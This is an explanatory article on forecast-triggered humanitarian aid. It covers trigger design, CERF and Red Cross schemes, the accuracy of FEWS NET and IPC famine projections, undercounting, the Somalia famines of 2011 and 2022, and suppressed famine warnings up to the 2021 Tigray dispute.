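# Forecast-triggered humanitarian aid: its track record and what it implies for automatic decisions by AI

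## How forecasts came to release aid money

Anticipatory action is humanitarian aid that agencies plan and finance in advance and deliver after a forecast but before the worst impact of a hazard such as a flood, drought or tropical storm. It relies on a trigger, which is a condition agreed beforehand, usually a forecast crossing a threshold, that releases money and starts planned activities. Aid organisations ran small projects of this kind in the 2010s, and by 2025 they had schemes in dozens of countries. The successes, failures and costs of those schemes are relevant to the wider question of when a model's prediction may set off a consequential action before any person has reviewed the decision, which AI has made pressing.

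Forecast-triggered aid, or anticipatory action, grew out of early warnings, which are forecasts or classifications of a coming crisis that inform people but release no money by themselves. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) traces it to warning systems dating back to the 1970s and to World Bank insurance models of the early 2000s. Humanitarian agencies had warnings long before they had a dependable way to act on them, and Somalia's 2011 famine is the standard example. *The long road to acting ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between warning and action to poor communication, weak local capacity, missing finance and a lack of political will. A trigger that releases money directly addresses the lack of finance and may make the decision less political, but it cannot supply a warehouse or a payment system where none exists.

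### Who issues the warnings

The best-known forecaster of hunger is the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States government founded in 1985 after famine in Ethiopia and Sudan. Its analysts use rainfall and satellite data, crop reports, food prices, and information about conflict and household incomes to project food insecurity several months ahead.

The IPC, or Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, is both a scale and the partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and regional bodies that maintains it. In each country, analysts from the government and the agencies examine the same evidence and try to agree on a phase for every area, for the present and for a coming period. FEWS NET uses a compatible scale but reaches its own conclusions, so its phases can differ from the IPC's.

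| IPC phase | Name | Condition of households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | They meet food and other basic needs without unusual measures |
| 2 | Stressed | They have just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | They go short of food, or avoid it only by selling things they need to earn a living |
| 4 | Emergency | They face large food gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or resort to extreme measures |
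| 5 | Catastrophe (households) or famine (areas) | They have almost no food left even after trying everything |

Analysts generally place an area in the most severe phase that at least a fifth of its people have reached. Famine requires more. An area is in famine when it crosses three thresholds together:

- Food consumption: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- Acute malnutrition: at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
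- Deaths: each day at least two in every 10,000 people, or four in every 10,000 children under five, die of starvation or of malnutrition combined with disease.

Some households can therefore be in phase 5 while their area is not in famine. Because the definition of famine includes deaths, confirmation comes too late to serve as a warning. Only a projection of famine, or worsening conditions across the lower phases, leaves time to act.

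Most triggers use weather and river forecasts from national weather services and international centres rather than IPC phases. *Anticipatory action* (2022), by staff of OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian work, gives one reason. A study in Somalia had found food insecurity awkward as a trigger because it reflects several shocks at once, which makes it unclear which action would do most good. A flood forecast makes it clearer what people will need. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, CERF (2025), reported that Guatemala's drought trigger uses the government's forecasts and historical data. Haiti's cyclone trigger uses a rainfall forecast and the US National Hurricane Center's storm track, which Haiti's hydrometeorological unit confirms.

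### How a trigger differs from relief and from insurance

In ordinary relief, agencies respond to observed harm. After a flood, they assess needs, ask donors for money and choose from whatever activities are still feasible. In anticipatory action, they respond to a level of risk, and they settle the money and the activities before the season starts. This gives them time to consult the people they mean to help, and gives those people time to move animals or buy food before roads close. But the agencies have to accept that events may not match the forecast.

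*Anticipatory action*, by OCHA staff, describes a drought trigger for Chad that shows how specific the condition can be. Once a month from March to June, managers check a forecast of total rainfall for July to September. The trigger fires if the forecast gives at least a 42.5% probability of below-average rain across at least 20% of the region of interest. If the forecasts stay below that level, managers run a second test in September, comparing vegetation growth since April with 80% of the long-term average. The forecast part should fire about once in four years and the observed part about once in 4.8 years. The second test is a fail-safe for a drought that the forecasts did not show, but it comes when the growing season is largely over.

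Parametric insurance resembles anticipatory aid because it also pays when an index crosses a threshold. The index may be rainfall, wind speed or a model's estimate of the harm, and nobody assesses actual losses. The two differ in who carries the financial risk. A policyholder typically pays regular premiums, as the Center for Global Development notes of catastrophe insurance in general, and an insurer bears the cost of a bad year, while an anticipatory scheme puts donors' own money at risk. They also differ in timing. Most parametric policies pay for something that has already happened, such as a failed rainy season, while an anticipatory trigger usually responds to a forecast. Both carry basis risk, the risk that what a scheme pays or does differs from what the event required.

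### The main schemes

The Red Cross movement pays for early action through the Disaster Response Emergency Fund of its international federation (IFRC-DREF). A national Red Cross or Red Crescent society writes a protocol that names the forecast, the threshold and the activities. Once the federation has approved the protocol, the fund pays when the forecast meets the threshold.

CERF is the UN's general emergency fund and, by its own account, the largest financier of anticipatory action. OCHA brokers agreements, called frameworks, among the UN agencies, governments and aid groups working in a country. Each framework has a trigger, a plan, pre-arranged money and a provision for learning from the result. OCHA and its partners design frameworks for shocks that come roughly once in three to five years, and leave ordinary seasonal need to other programmes. The first framework, for drought in Somalia,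 was approved in 2019, and its money was released in 2020. By November 2025 CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks, some still under development, in 20 countries. The money comes from the same fund as CERF's ordinary emergency grants, so it does not sit unused between triggers.

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, builds anticipatory plans with governments and helps improve the forecasts behind them. WFP's *Anticipatory Action Year in Focus 2025* reports $89 million in pre-arranged finance for this work and more than 6.3 million people protected, in 47 countries. WFP also arranges disaster insurance, and by its own count these policies provided $361 million of protection in 2024.

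Start Network is an alliance of non-governmental aid organisations whose members can draw on pooled funds. One of these funds, Start Ready, covers crises that recur predictably enough to model. African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, instead has an insurance company that sells governments parametric cover, mainly against drought. A model uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought has affected, and that estimate determines the payout.

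### From forecast to payment on the Benue River

A scheme for river floods in Nigeria, which OCHA, its partners and the government launched in 2025, shows the usual sequence. The forecasts came from the Global Flood Awareness System, a European service that runs many weather forecasts through a model of the world's rivers to estimate how likely each river is to reach flood level. The scheme's designers had set thresholds for the Benue River. Under CERF's procedure for anticipatory grants, most of the paperwork is done before the flood season, when agencies prepare and submit their applications and the fund reviews and approves them.

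On 7 September 2025 the forecast for the Benue crossed the thresholds. CERF released $5 million, and a separate UN-managed fund for Nigeria added $2 million. Five UN agencies and local organisations used the money to help about 350,000 people with cash, food, clean water, health services and shelter. Once a scheme has paid out, it needs new money before it can cover a second flood. By mid-November no money remained pre-arranged for Nigerian floods, and the framework was being revised.

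For sudden hazards, CERF often uses a two-stage trigger. A first signal starts readiness work, such as positioning supplies. CERF keeps the money for action in reserve until a second signal releases it. This limits the loss if the forecast weakens between the two stages.

Releasing the funds is rarely the slow part. When Hurricane Melissa approached Cuba in October 2025, the framework there activated within four minutes of the forecast reaching the thresholds. The storm made landfall five days later, so everything else had to be done within that lead time, the interval between the trigger and the event's impact. The OCHA staff explained in *Anticipatory action* that when the window is about a week, the transfer from CERF to an agency and on to its local partners can cause delays, so some activities are possible only if the agency advances its own cash. Buying and moving goods takes longer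 still. Sending cash by mobile phone avoids much of that delay. In Bangladesh in 2024, a woman named Salma received CERF-funded cash from WFP 24 hours before the flood reached her, according to allAfrica's *UN Launches Insurance Safety Net to Help Protect Families Before Disasters Strike* (2026), which carries OCHA's own announcement. She bought dry food and firewood, and raised her bed and her livestock pens above the water. This is one story from an agency with an interest in telling it, but it shows how much a person can do to prepare when cash arrives even a day before a flood.

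### Four possible outcomes

Every season in which a scheme is in force ends in one of four ways.

| | The event came | No event came |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger fired** | Hit: aid went out ahead of a real shock | False alarm: aid went out and no shock followed |
| **The trigger did not fire** | Miss: the shock arrived and the scheme paid nothing | Correct inaction: the scheme rightly held its money |

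"The event" here must mean the hazard, such as a river rising above a stated level, and not the suffering it causes. Early aid should reduce that suffering, so judging forecasts by the harm that followed would mean counting the most successful uses of aid as false alarms.

Two measures of false alarms are easy to confuse. Suppose a scheme runs for 20 seasons, five of which bring a flood. Its trigger fires five times, with three hits and two false alarms, and it misses two floods. The false alarm ratio is the share of activations that no event followed, which is two out of five, or 40%. The other measure is the share of seasons without a flood in which the trigger fired, which is two out of 15, or 13%. An official who hears "13%" will expect far fewer wasted payments than one who hears "40%". The example also shows how little evidence a scheme for rare shocks accumulates. There were only five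 floods in 20 years, and missing one more would have lowered the share caught from 60% to 40%.

### How much money moves this way

The Anticipation Hub, a platform through which the organisations in this field pool their data, counts activations, the occasions on which a scheme releases its money and carries out its plan. In 2025 there were 146 activations in 54 countries, which released almost $120 million and reached 9.6 million people, according to the Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The Hub had earlier counted 47 activations in 2022, 98 in 2023 and 121 in 2024. The number of active frameworks rose from 154 in 2024 to 262 in 2025. The money released has grown more slowly than the number of activations. The 2024 activations drew on $110.7 million, so the average per activation fell from about $915,000 in 2024 to about $820,000 in 2025. A few large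 funders provide much of the money. CERF's ten activations between January and mid-November 2025 released $37.95 million, equal to nearly a third of the year's total.

The Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3* explain that the total for "people reached" includes people who received only an early warning, whom some organisations do not count as beneficiaries. The 262 frameworks were each active at some point in the year, but not necessarily at the same time. Not all of the 146 activations were automatic decisions. The definition in the Anticipation Hub's *Table A1. Activations in 2025* (2025) includes money released on a "risk assessment" as well as on a forecast, and some frameworks have no pre-agreed sum, so people decide the amount at the time.

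Total humanitarian funding fell from $47 billion in 2023 to $33 billion in 2025, according to the director of ALNAP, a research network that tracks it, quoted in UN Transcripts' *Evidence in an Era of Change* (2026). The $120 million of forecast-triggered aid released in 2025 was about 0.4% of that year's total, in line with Labeille and Kirby's estimate of less than half a percent. In 2024, a group of donors and agencies had urged donors to aim for at least 5%. Forecast-triggered aid could grow considerably, since roughly a fifth of humanitarian needs arise from highly predictable shocks, according to ALNAP's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2025* (2025).

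A larger figure, just under 2%, often appears in the same discussions. It covers all pre-arranged finance, which includes insurance as well as anticipatory action. The UN used it on 12 November 2026 when it launched a Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, in Antalya. The platform has six members: OCHA, WFP, the children's fund UNICEF, and the UN bodies for agriculture, migration and refugees. They aim to secure access to more than $3 billion in risk financing and protect 75 million people by 2030, according to FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026). These are targets for cover, which pays out only if triggers fire. WFP's figure for 2026, nearly $211 million to protect up to 9.6 million people, is also for cover (allAfrica, *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31*, 2026). The match with the 9.6 million people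 whom activations reached in 2025 is a coincidence.

The platform's first results were insurance policies for the anticipatory schemes themselves. allAfrica reported that insurers will pay CERF up to $40 million if its anticipatory payments pass $61.5 million within the policy period, which the fund's modellers expect about once in ten years. UNICEF took out a parallel policy for the $5 million it contributes to ten of the same frameworks. CERF's payout depends on how much money it allocates, regardless of damage, so a false alarm counts toward it as much as a correct forecast that releases the same amount.

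## How accurate famine early warning has been

Most triggers use weather forecasts, but aid agencies have more years of experience forecasting hunger. FEWS NET has warned of food shortages since the 1980s, and several research teams have compared its projections with what its analysts later found. The projections were right about four times in five, but always predicting "no change" would have been almost as accurate, because most areas stay in the same phase of food insecurity from one report to the next.

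### How analysts make a projection

FEWS NET's analysts first judge which phase each area is in now. They then set out assumptions about the months ahead, such as how much rain will fall, what staple foods will cost, whether fighting will spread and how much aid will arrive. From these they build the scenario they consider most likely and project each area's phase under it, for the next few months and for a later period. Since 2016 they have published these outlooks every February, June and October.

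FEWS NET gives each area one phase without a probability, so researchers can count how often the phase was right but cannot tell whether the analysts were as confident as they should have been. Testing that requires comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies. If forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are reliable, for example, rain follows about seven in ten of them.

The IPC decides its phases by committee. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Michelson, Baylis and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Each country's working group meets two to four times a year. Its members look at household surveys, which measure such things as the variety of people's diets, how often they go hungry and whether they have begun to skip meals. These indicators often point to different phases for the same place at the same time. The analysts also consider prices,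 conflict and natural hazards. They debate behind closed doors and must agree on both the number of people in each phase and the phase of the whole area.

Agreement of this kind can hide doubts. For *Independent Review of the IPC in Somalia*, Buchanan-Smith, Cocking and Moallin (2023) interviewed more than 90 people after five donors complained about the process there. The FSNAU, a unit of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, had invented the IPC in Somalia in 2004 and still dominated the country's analyses. It chaired the workshops, ran most of the discussion and relied on its own seasonal surveys. Some participants said its leaders had cut off challenges too early. The reviewers found no open disagreement in two years of analyses, but several participants privately questioned how the group had reached its projections. The review did not judge whether the results were accurate.

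### How researchers score the projections

Researchers compare, for example, a June projection for October with the October assessment, area by area. If analysts projected phase 3 for an area and then assessed it as phase 3 in October, the projection counts as correct.

*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) found that projections for 25 African countries between 2009 and 2020 were 84% accurate. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) put accuracy at 78% for 24 African countries and Yemen from 2016 onwards. The two figures are not directly comparable because Backer and Billing divided the map into equal squares, which gave larger zones more weight, while the later study counted each combination of district and livelihood zone once, regardless of population. Neither figure measures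 the share of people whose situation the analysts forecast correctly.

The later study found few projections off by two phases or more. But an error of one phase can matter a great deal, because the IPC's guidance calls for urgent action at phase 3. Accuracy was about three points lower from 2020 onwards than in 2017–2019, although more data had become available. The worst round was in mid-2020, when analysts overestimated the effects of the pandemic and projected emergencies in Yemen and Sudan that did not occur.

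Both studies check FEWS NET's projections against FEWS NET's own later assessments. If its analysts overlooked the same hungry people in both June and October, the June projection would count as correct.

### Accuracy when conditions change

Suppose 100 areas are in phase 2, and ten of them fall into phase 3 over the next season. One forecaster always predicts no change. Another predicts that 14 areas will enter phase 3 and is right about six.

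| | Always predicts no change | Sometimes predicts a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Areas that entered phase 3 and were correctly forecast | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Areas that stayed in phase 2 but were forecast to leave it | 0 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| Forecasts that were correct | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

An agency choosing between them on overall accuracy would pick the forecaster who never warns of anything.

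*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* compared FEWS NET's projections with three mechanical rules. The projections were 78% accurate. Repeating each area's last assessed phase was 76% accurate, taking the worse of the last two phases was 74% accurate, and copying the phase from the same season a year earlier was 67% accurate.

The no-change rule's 76% score means that about 24% of areas changed phase, for better or worse, between one report and the next. A forecaster beats the rule if its correct predictions of change outnumber its false predictions of change in areas that stay the same. FEWS NET's score implies a margin of only roughly two in every hundred forecasts. Its analysts may have caught many changes while making nearly as many false predictions, or they may have seldom predicted change at all. Overall accuracy is the same in either case, though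 the first kind of forecaster would be far more useful to an aid agency.

Studies of how well early warning predicts changes in food security have had mixed results. *How accurate is food security early warning?* (Choularton and Krishnamurthy, 2019) found that FEWS NET was mostly accurate in Ethiopia but inconsistent when areas moved from food security into crisis. *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions* (Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva) extended the work to the Greater Horn of Africa and found that analysts predicted changes better in areas where changes were frequent, possibly because they understood the causes better. This suggests that warnings of unusual crises may be less reliable. Backer and Billing found that accuracy dropped sharply as food insecurity became more severe.

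Unforeseen weather and conflict caused most of the error in the Horn, and weather caused more of it than conflict. Accuracy was only 57% in Somalia, where forecasters missed the exceptionally heavy rain of late 2019, which brought floods after a long drought. It was 60% in South Sudan, where violence repeatedly made the projections wrong, and about 92% in Uganda, largely because most of the country is food secure most of the time.

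### Whether the assessments undercount hungry people

All these scores treat a later assessment as the truth. Lentz and colleagues examined whether the IPC's assessments are accurate enough to be used this way. They interviewed 21 people who worked on the IPC or used its results, and heard a common suspicion that working groups inflate the numbers to attract money. Their data suggested that the groups understate the numbers instead.

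The researchers looked first at the 20% threshold for phase 3. Most working groups round the share of people in phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5%. If the threshold did not influence them, the number of areas at each multiple of 5% should follow a smooth curve. The researchers fitted such a curve to 9,394 assessments made in 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. There were 46% more areas at 15% than expected from the curve, 15% fewer at 25%, and 19% fewer at 30%. Working groups seem to have placed many areas just below the threshold that signals an urgent need for aid.

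For 1,849 of the assessments, the researchers also had the household indicators that the working groups had used. They calculated the share of people in phase 3 or worse that each indicator implied, and took a simple average. This gave 293.1 million people, 66.2 million more than the working groups' 226.9 million. The headline finding that the IPC misses about one in five acutely hungry people comes from this gap. The researchers roughly estimate that areas near the 20% threshold account for only about 6.5% of the gap.

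The undercount was larger where the indicators disagreed more. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Baylis says committees fear being accused of exaggeration and so, "when in doubt, they undercount." Leaving out any single indicator did not change the result. Working groups may also have lowered their estimates because they expected aid to arrive, but the researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where the evidence for it was weak. The researchers found no undercount of people in phase 4 or worse, so the finding concerns the onset of crisis more than famine.

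The clustering below 20% is the stronger evidence, since it requires only that real hunger would not naturally cluster there. The one-in-five figure depends on a simple average being closer to the truth than the committee's judgment. The IPC trains its analysts not to average the indicators, because they mean different things in different places. Eating wild foods, for example, is a sign of distress in some communities and ordinary in others. Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* also reports very low correlations between the indicators, even those meant to measure similar things, which makes their average a weak standard. Lentz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the true number.

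The IPC itself commissioned the underlying research in 2022. EDGE Lab (2024), Baylis's research group, reproduced a summary from the IPC's website. According to the summary, working groups classify too few people as being in crisis, and their severity classifications closely follow the IPC's technical manual. The researchers also compared the IPC's forecasts with its later assessments and found no systematic tendency to predict too much or too little hunger. They recommended placing automated analyses alongside the committee's conclusions, with documentation, and repeating the accuracy study after five years.

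A scheme that releases aid when an area enters phase 3 would have a practical problem at that threshold, because it would depend on the number that committees appear to adjust slightly downwards.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Researchers can check a flood forecast against the level of the river, which aid does not change. A famine projection forecasts the harm itself, which aid can reduce. Michelson says of the IPC's assessments that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong." A projection will look wrong if aid prevents the deaths, and right if donors ignore the warning and people die.

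The distortion is probably greatest for the most severe warnings, because these attract the most aid. Some of the fall in accuracy that Backer and Billing found at higher levels of food insecurity may therefore be due to successful relief rather than poor forecasting, but their comparison cannot separate the two.

One remedy is to state how much aid a projection assumes, then check how much arrived. The IPC's rules already require analysts to take expected aid into account, but in Somalia, Buchanan-Smith and colleagues found that many participants did not understand how the analysts did this and some disputed the results. Interviewees considered estimates of aid unreliable beyond three months. Some suggested that a large enough gap between expected and actual aid should cancel a projection or require a new analysis.

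### Somalia in 2022

By mid-2022 Somalia had suffered a run of failed rainy seasons, along with conflict and high food prices. The IPC had warned in April that there was a risk of famine and in June that the risk had increased. Surveys in June and July then found conditions close to the famine thresholds in Baidoa and Burhakaba, two districts of the southern Bay region (Acted, 2022).

| Measure | Group | Rate | Famine threshold |
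|---|---|---|---|
| Acute malnutrition | Displaced people in Baidoa | 28.6% | 30% |
| Acute malnutrition | Farming and herding households in both districts | 24.9% | 30% |
| Deaths per 10,000 people a day | Farming and herding households in both districts | 1.69 | 2 |
| Deaths per 10,000 children under five a day | Farming and herding households in both districts | 3.72 | 4 |

The IPC convenes a panel of experts, the Famine Review Committee, when an analysis points to famine. The committee finished its review on 1 September and agreed that these groups were in phase 4 and that famine was likely between October and December, according to the Feinstein International Center's *Dan Maxwell and Famine Review Committee Activated on Somalia* (2022). On 5 September, *Somalia Food Security Alert* (2022), issued by FEWS NET and the FSNAU, gave the same projection. It assumed that very little food aid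 would reach these areas in November and December because agencies lacked the money.

On 13 December 2022, the IPC reported that 214,000 people in Somalia were in phase 5 but that no area was in famine. It projected famine for April to June 2023 among the same groups and among displaced people in Mogadishu (The Irish Times, *Somalia in crisis but not yet at famine levels*, 2022). The projection took into account an expected fall in aid funding. By the end of February, the analysts no longer considered famine the most likely outcome, and the IPC never classified one.

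Many people still died. *Examining Mortality in Somalia* (2023) estimates that the drought caused 43,000 more deaths than would have occurred at 2015–2016 mortality levels, about half of them among children under five. An update covering January 2022 to June 2024 raised the total to 71,100, according to UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* (2025). These figures come from a statistical model and depend on treating 2015–2016 mortality as normal. The first estimate drew on 238 mortality surveys. For comparison, Imperial College London's *Somalia drought may have caused more than 20,000 child deaths* cites an earlier estimate of 45,000 excess deaths in the 2017–2018 drought.

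The national death rate stayed far below the famine threshold. UNICEF's *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022* estimates that it rose from 0.33 to 0.38 deaths per 10,000 people a day during 2022. A drought can kill tens of thousands of people across a country without any one area meeting the definition of famine.

Aid agencies concluded that they had averted a famine. Global Issues' *Somalia* (2022) reported that in December OCHA credited host communities and relief teams. There is good evidence for this conclusion. The September projection assumed very little food aid in the threatened areas, but by December food assistance was reaching 5.8 million people across the country. Humanitarian funding for Somalia was also higher in 2022 than in the food crises of 2011 and 2017. Buchanan-Smith and colleagues thought it highly likely that the IPC's warnings had contributed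 to this, but did not try to measure how much.

A sceptic can reply that the analysts predicted famine twice and were wrong both times. Their predictions depended on a forecast of aid, which was too low. Besides the increase in aid, the IPC was also reporting a better rainfall forecast and lower food prices by April 2023. The reviewers mention a separate report that criticised the IPC for failing to adapt to ten years of change in Somali society and in people's capacity to withstand shocks, a failure that might lead analysts to overestimate hunger. The agencies that declared the famine averted were also among those that had raised and spent the aid money.

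The disagreement is partly about what the analysts had predicted. Their headline projection in September was that famine would occur unless aid urgently reached the people most in need. Aid did increase, so that claim was never tested. As an unconditional prediction of famine by December, it was wrong. It is hard to argue that the danger was imaginary, since surveys in June and July had already found a death rate among young children at 93% of the famine threshold. But nobody knows whether the rate would have crossed the threshold without the extra aid. An aid scheme triggered by the two projections would have to record two false alarms, although its money would have gone to people in extreme need during a drought that killed tens of thousands.

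### What conflict does to the evidence

Conflict makes hunger harder to forecast and harder to measure. *How do information problems constrain anticipating, mitigating, and responding to crises?* (Lentz and Maxwell, 2022) draws together six studies based on interviews with more than 400 people. Violent conflict was a main driver of 13 of the 15 worst humanitarian crises of 2021, and analysts had few good ways to predict it. Fighting also keeps survey teams out, and warring governments sometimes obstruct data collection.

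When survey teams cannot reach an area, analysts extrapolate from other places or monitor it remotely, and the results can be hard to believe. In early 2023 the IPC put Garissa county in north-eastern Kenya in phase 3 and projected that it would worsen to phase 4. Just across the border, it put part of Somalia's Lower Juba region in phase 1, the mildest, and projected no change. According to Buchanan-Smith and colleagues, the analysts did not adequately explain the difference.

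Famine is the hardest phase to establish because it requires data on deaths. The IPC therefore introduced a "famine likely" classification in version 3.0 of its manual, Bizcommunity reported, which analysts can use when the evidence points to famine but is not enough for a full classification. In Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul*, the epidemiologist L.H. Lumey argues that the death-rate thresholds need revision because the IPC developed them for rural Africa and they do not suit middle-income cities. Lumey and colleagues, who discuss Gaza among other crises, want to rely on earlier signs of famine.

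Data on food crises are also becoming scarcer. *When crises disappear from view* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, attributes major gaps, including in Somalia and Nigeria, to funding cuts and declining survey coverage. One international report on food crises had no usable data for 18 of the 65 countries and territories it set out to cover, its worst coverage in a decade, according to Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark*. Satellite images and machine-learning models can fill some of the gaps, but *When crises disappear from view* argues that they cannot replace regular household surveys.

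FEWS NET's accuracy across all the places at risk is probably also lower than the 78% or 84% that researchers measured, because some data are missing. Researchers can score a projection only where analysts later assessed the same area. Many places drop out of the assessments because of fighting, which is also a major cause of wrong projections.

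## When famine warnings were ignored, suppressed or overruled

A correct famine warning can fail in three ways. Donors may receive it and not pay. People with power over the analysts may stop them from publishing it. Once it is public, a government may reject it or get it withdrawn. Releasing money automatically remedies donors' hesitation. It helps much less when a government controls the data or a funder controls the forecaster, as happened in the main disputes since 2021.

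### Somalia's eleven months of warnings

Somalia had good rains in mid-2010, and fewer people were short of food. That August the FSNAU warned that a poor season could easily reverse the gains, and FEWS NET issued an alert about La Niña, a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa. Over the next 11 months the two organisations produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors, according to Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012), a study for the think tank Chatham House. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by the FSNAU nutrition analysts Nur, Busili and colleagues, lists the main warnings.

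| Date | Warning or event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET warns that La Niña could damage the harvest due in February |
| 2 November 2010 | FEWS NET advises that supporting people's livelihoods in advance could soften the effects |
| 16 December 2010 | The FSNAU expects a severe crisis to persist across most of the south |
| 26 January 2011 | The FSNAU reports crop failure and a severe water shortage |
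| 15 March 2011 | FEWS NET and other agencies forecast poor rains from March to May and a worsening crisis |
| 21 March 2011 | FEWS NET and the FSNAU warn that extreme food insecurity is likely |
| 6 May 2011 | FEWS NET reports that the April rains were poor |
| 20 June 2011 | The FSNAU reports record food prices after two poor rainy seasons |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two areas of the south |

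Despite the warnings, funding for Somalia rose sharply only after famine was declared. Aid agencies appealed for $530 million in late 2010 and did not raise the figure to more than $1 billion until August 2011, according to ENN, a network of nutrition specialists. Donors had given $309 million by the day of the declaration. The total reached $625 million a month later, so they gave more in those 31 days than in the previous seven months.

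In surveys in July 2011, Nur and colleagues found that 58% of children in farming and herding households in Somalia's Bay region were acutely malnourished, almost twice the famine threshold. Among displaced people in the Afgoye corridor outside Mogadishu, 5.68 people in every 10,000 were dying each day, nearly three times the threshold. The UN declared famine in further areas in August and September. It declared the famine over in February 2012, after a large relief effort and better rains than usual.

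The standard estimate, from Checchi and Robinson's *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012* (2013), is 258,000 deaths above normal between October 2010 and April 2012, with a range of 244,000 to 273,000. About half were children under five. Deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before relief began to move, according to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*. They peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and August 2011, as UN News reported in *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013). The famine declaration came in July 2011, the third month of that peak.

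FEWS NET and the FSNAU commissioned the study, which gave them a stake in its findings, although epidemiologists at two universities did the work. Its figure of 258,000 deaths covers the whole emergency. Nobody has established how many of those people earlier money would have saved, and the war would have killed some of them whatever donors did.

The warnings also look clearer in retrospect than they did at the time. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) says that FEWS NET gave a specific famine warning in March 2011, but the warning was that famine was possible if the April–June rains failed, and nobody yet knew whether they would. One donor told Bailey that a similar warning in February was "not useful to unlock resources". Somalia was also in a permanent state of emergency, and a humanitarian worker said that its map was "painted red every year". A donor who waited for the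 rains would have had firm evidence by May or June, but only weeks left to act.

### Why donors held back

Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group that the United States had designated a terrorist organisation, controlled much of southern Somalia. American law made it a crime to have financial dealings with the group or give it material support. Aid workers faced up to 15 years in prison if supplies ended up in its hands. Agencies were afraid to operate in the area and struggled to get money for it. Funding for south and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support.

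Donors had reason to be concerned. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) describes a UN monitoring exercise in 2009 that reported large diversions of food aid, including to al-Shabaab. WFP, whose staff had suffered repeated attacks, left the area in January 2010. Al-Shabaab then banned WFP, and in November 2011, in the middle of the famine, it banned 16 more UN agencies and aid groups. It also reportedly restricted people's movement out of the worst areas and taxed farmers who had little left.

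The United States partly relaxed its legal restrictions once the famine was in the news. Bailey's interpretation is that donor governments had cared more about keeping aid from al-Shabaab than about preventing a famine, until public attention changed the political risks. He also mentions the possibility that governments deliberately withheld aid to weaken al-Shabaab, but calls it unproven.

Politics has also sped up aid. Donors responded slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000, when they were frustrated by its war with Eritrea. They responded much faster and more generously in 2003, after Ethiopia had become an ally in the American "war on terror".

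Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, agencies and early-warning providers, and found that officials have reasons to delay aid even when there is no war. If an official pays for a crisis that never arrives, the wasted taxpayers' money can be traced to that official, while the blame for waiting is shared with every other donor. If early aid works, nobody can easily prove that it prevented anything. "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line," one agency worker said. Television coverage gives officials a reason to spend quickly, but only once there is suffering to film. One interviewee recalled a minister's office calling, after coverage of an emergency, for "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon".

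Bailey argues that donors were too afraid of false alarms. Using estimates for drought in southern Ethiopia, he calculates that a donor could fund early action almost eight times for the cost of one late emergency response. For Wajir, a district of Kenya, the figure is three. These costs are modelled and assume that early action would work as planned.

The agencies share responsibility. According to Seal and Bailey, they did not ask for more money before the declaration because they thought doing so was politically unrealistic. They also made no plan to replace WFP in the south, although WFP was still formally the provider of last resort. National staff at one agency were slow to raise the alarm because they wrongly believed that an emergency response would put them over budget.

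### Warnings that analysts could not publish

The Somali warnings were public, but in some countries the people responsible for a famine can prevent analysts from describing it, particularly when the government is fighting a war and oversees data collection. Lentz and Maxwell heard of officials who refused or delayed permission for surveys, stopped analyses, suppressed reports and sometimes threatened analysts.

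Some analysts censored themselves. In South Sudan, several told interviewers that they had left the people in famine (phase 5) out of an analysis. The published numbers fit this account. In more than a dozen analyses, the number of people rose with each phase up to phase 4, then dropped to zero in phase 5. Nearly half the areas in one analysis of Yemen had the same pattern. Because phase 5 has a demanding definition, the pattern alone does not prove that anyone removed people from a particular table, but together with the analysts' statements it is good evidence that the practice existed.

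No one knows how often famine warnings are suppressed, because a blocked warning usually leaves no public record. Studies that compare projections with later assessments cannot detect suppression either if the same pressure kept famine out of both.

### Tigray, 2021

In November 2020, war broke out in Ethiopia's northern region of Tigray between the federal government and the region's ruling party. On 10 June 2021 the IPC estimated that 353,000 people in Tigray and neighbouring areas were in phase 5, the largest number since Somalia's famine. The UN's humanitarian chief, Mark Lowcock, said the same day that there was famine in Tigray, although the IPC had not classified any area as being in famine.

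Ethiopia's government refused to endorse the findings. The head of its disaster agency said there was no food shortage, and officials complained that the analysts had not consulted the authorities enough or been open about their methods. The complaint about consultation had some basis, since the IPC normally works by consensus. But the government was at war in the area and had an obvious interest in the result, and consensus gives a government in that position a veto. The IPC therefore published the analysis and stated that the government did not endorse it.

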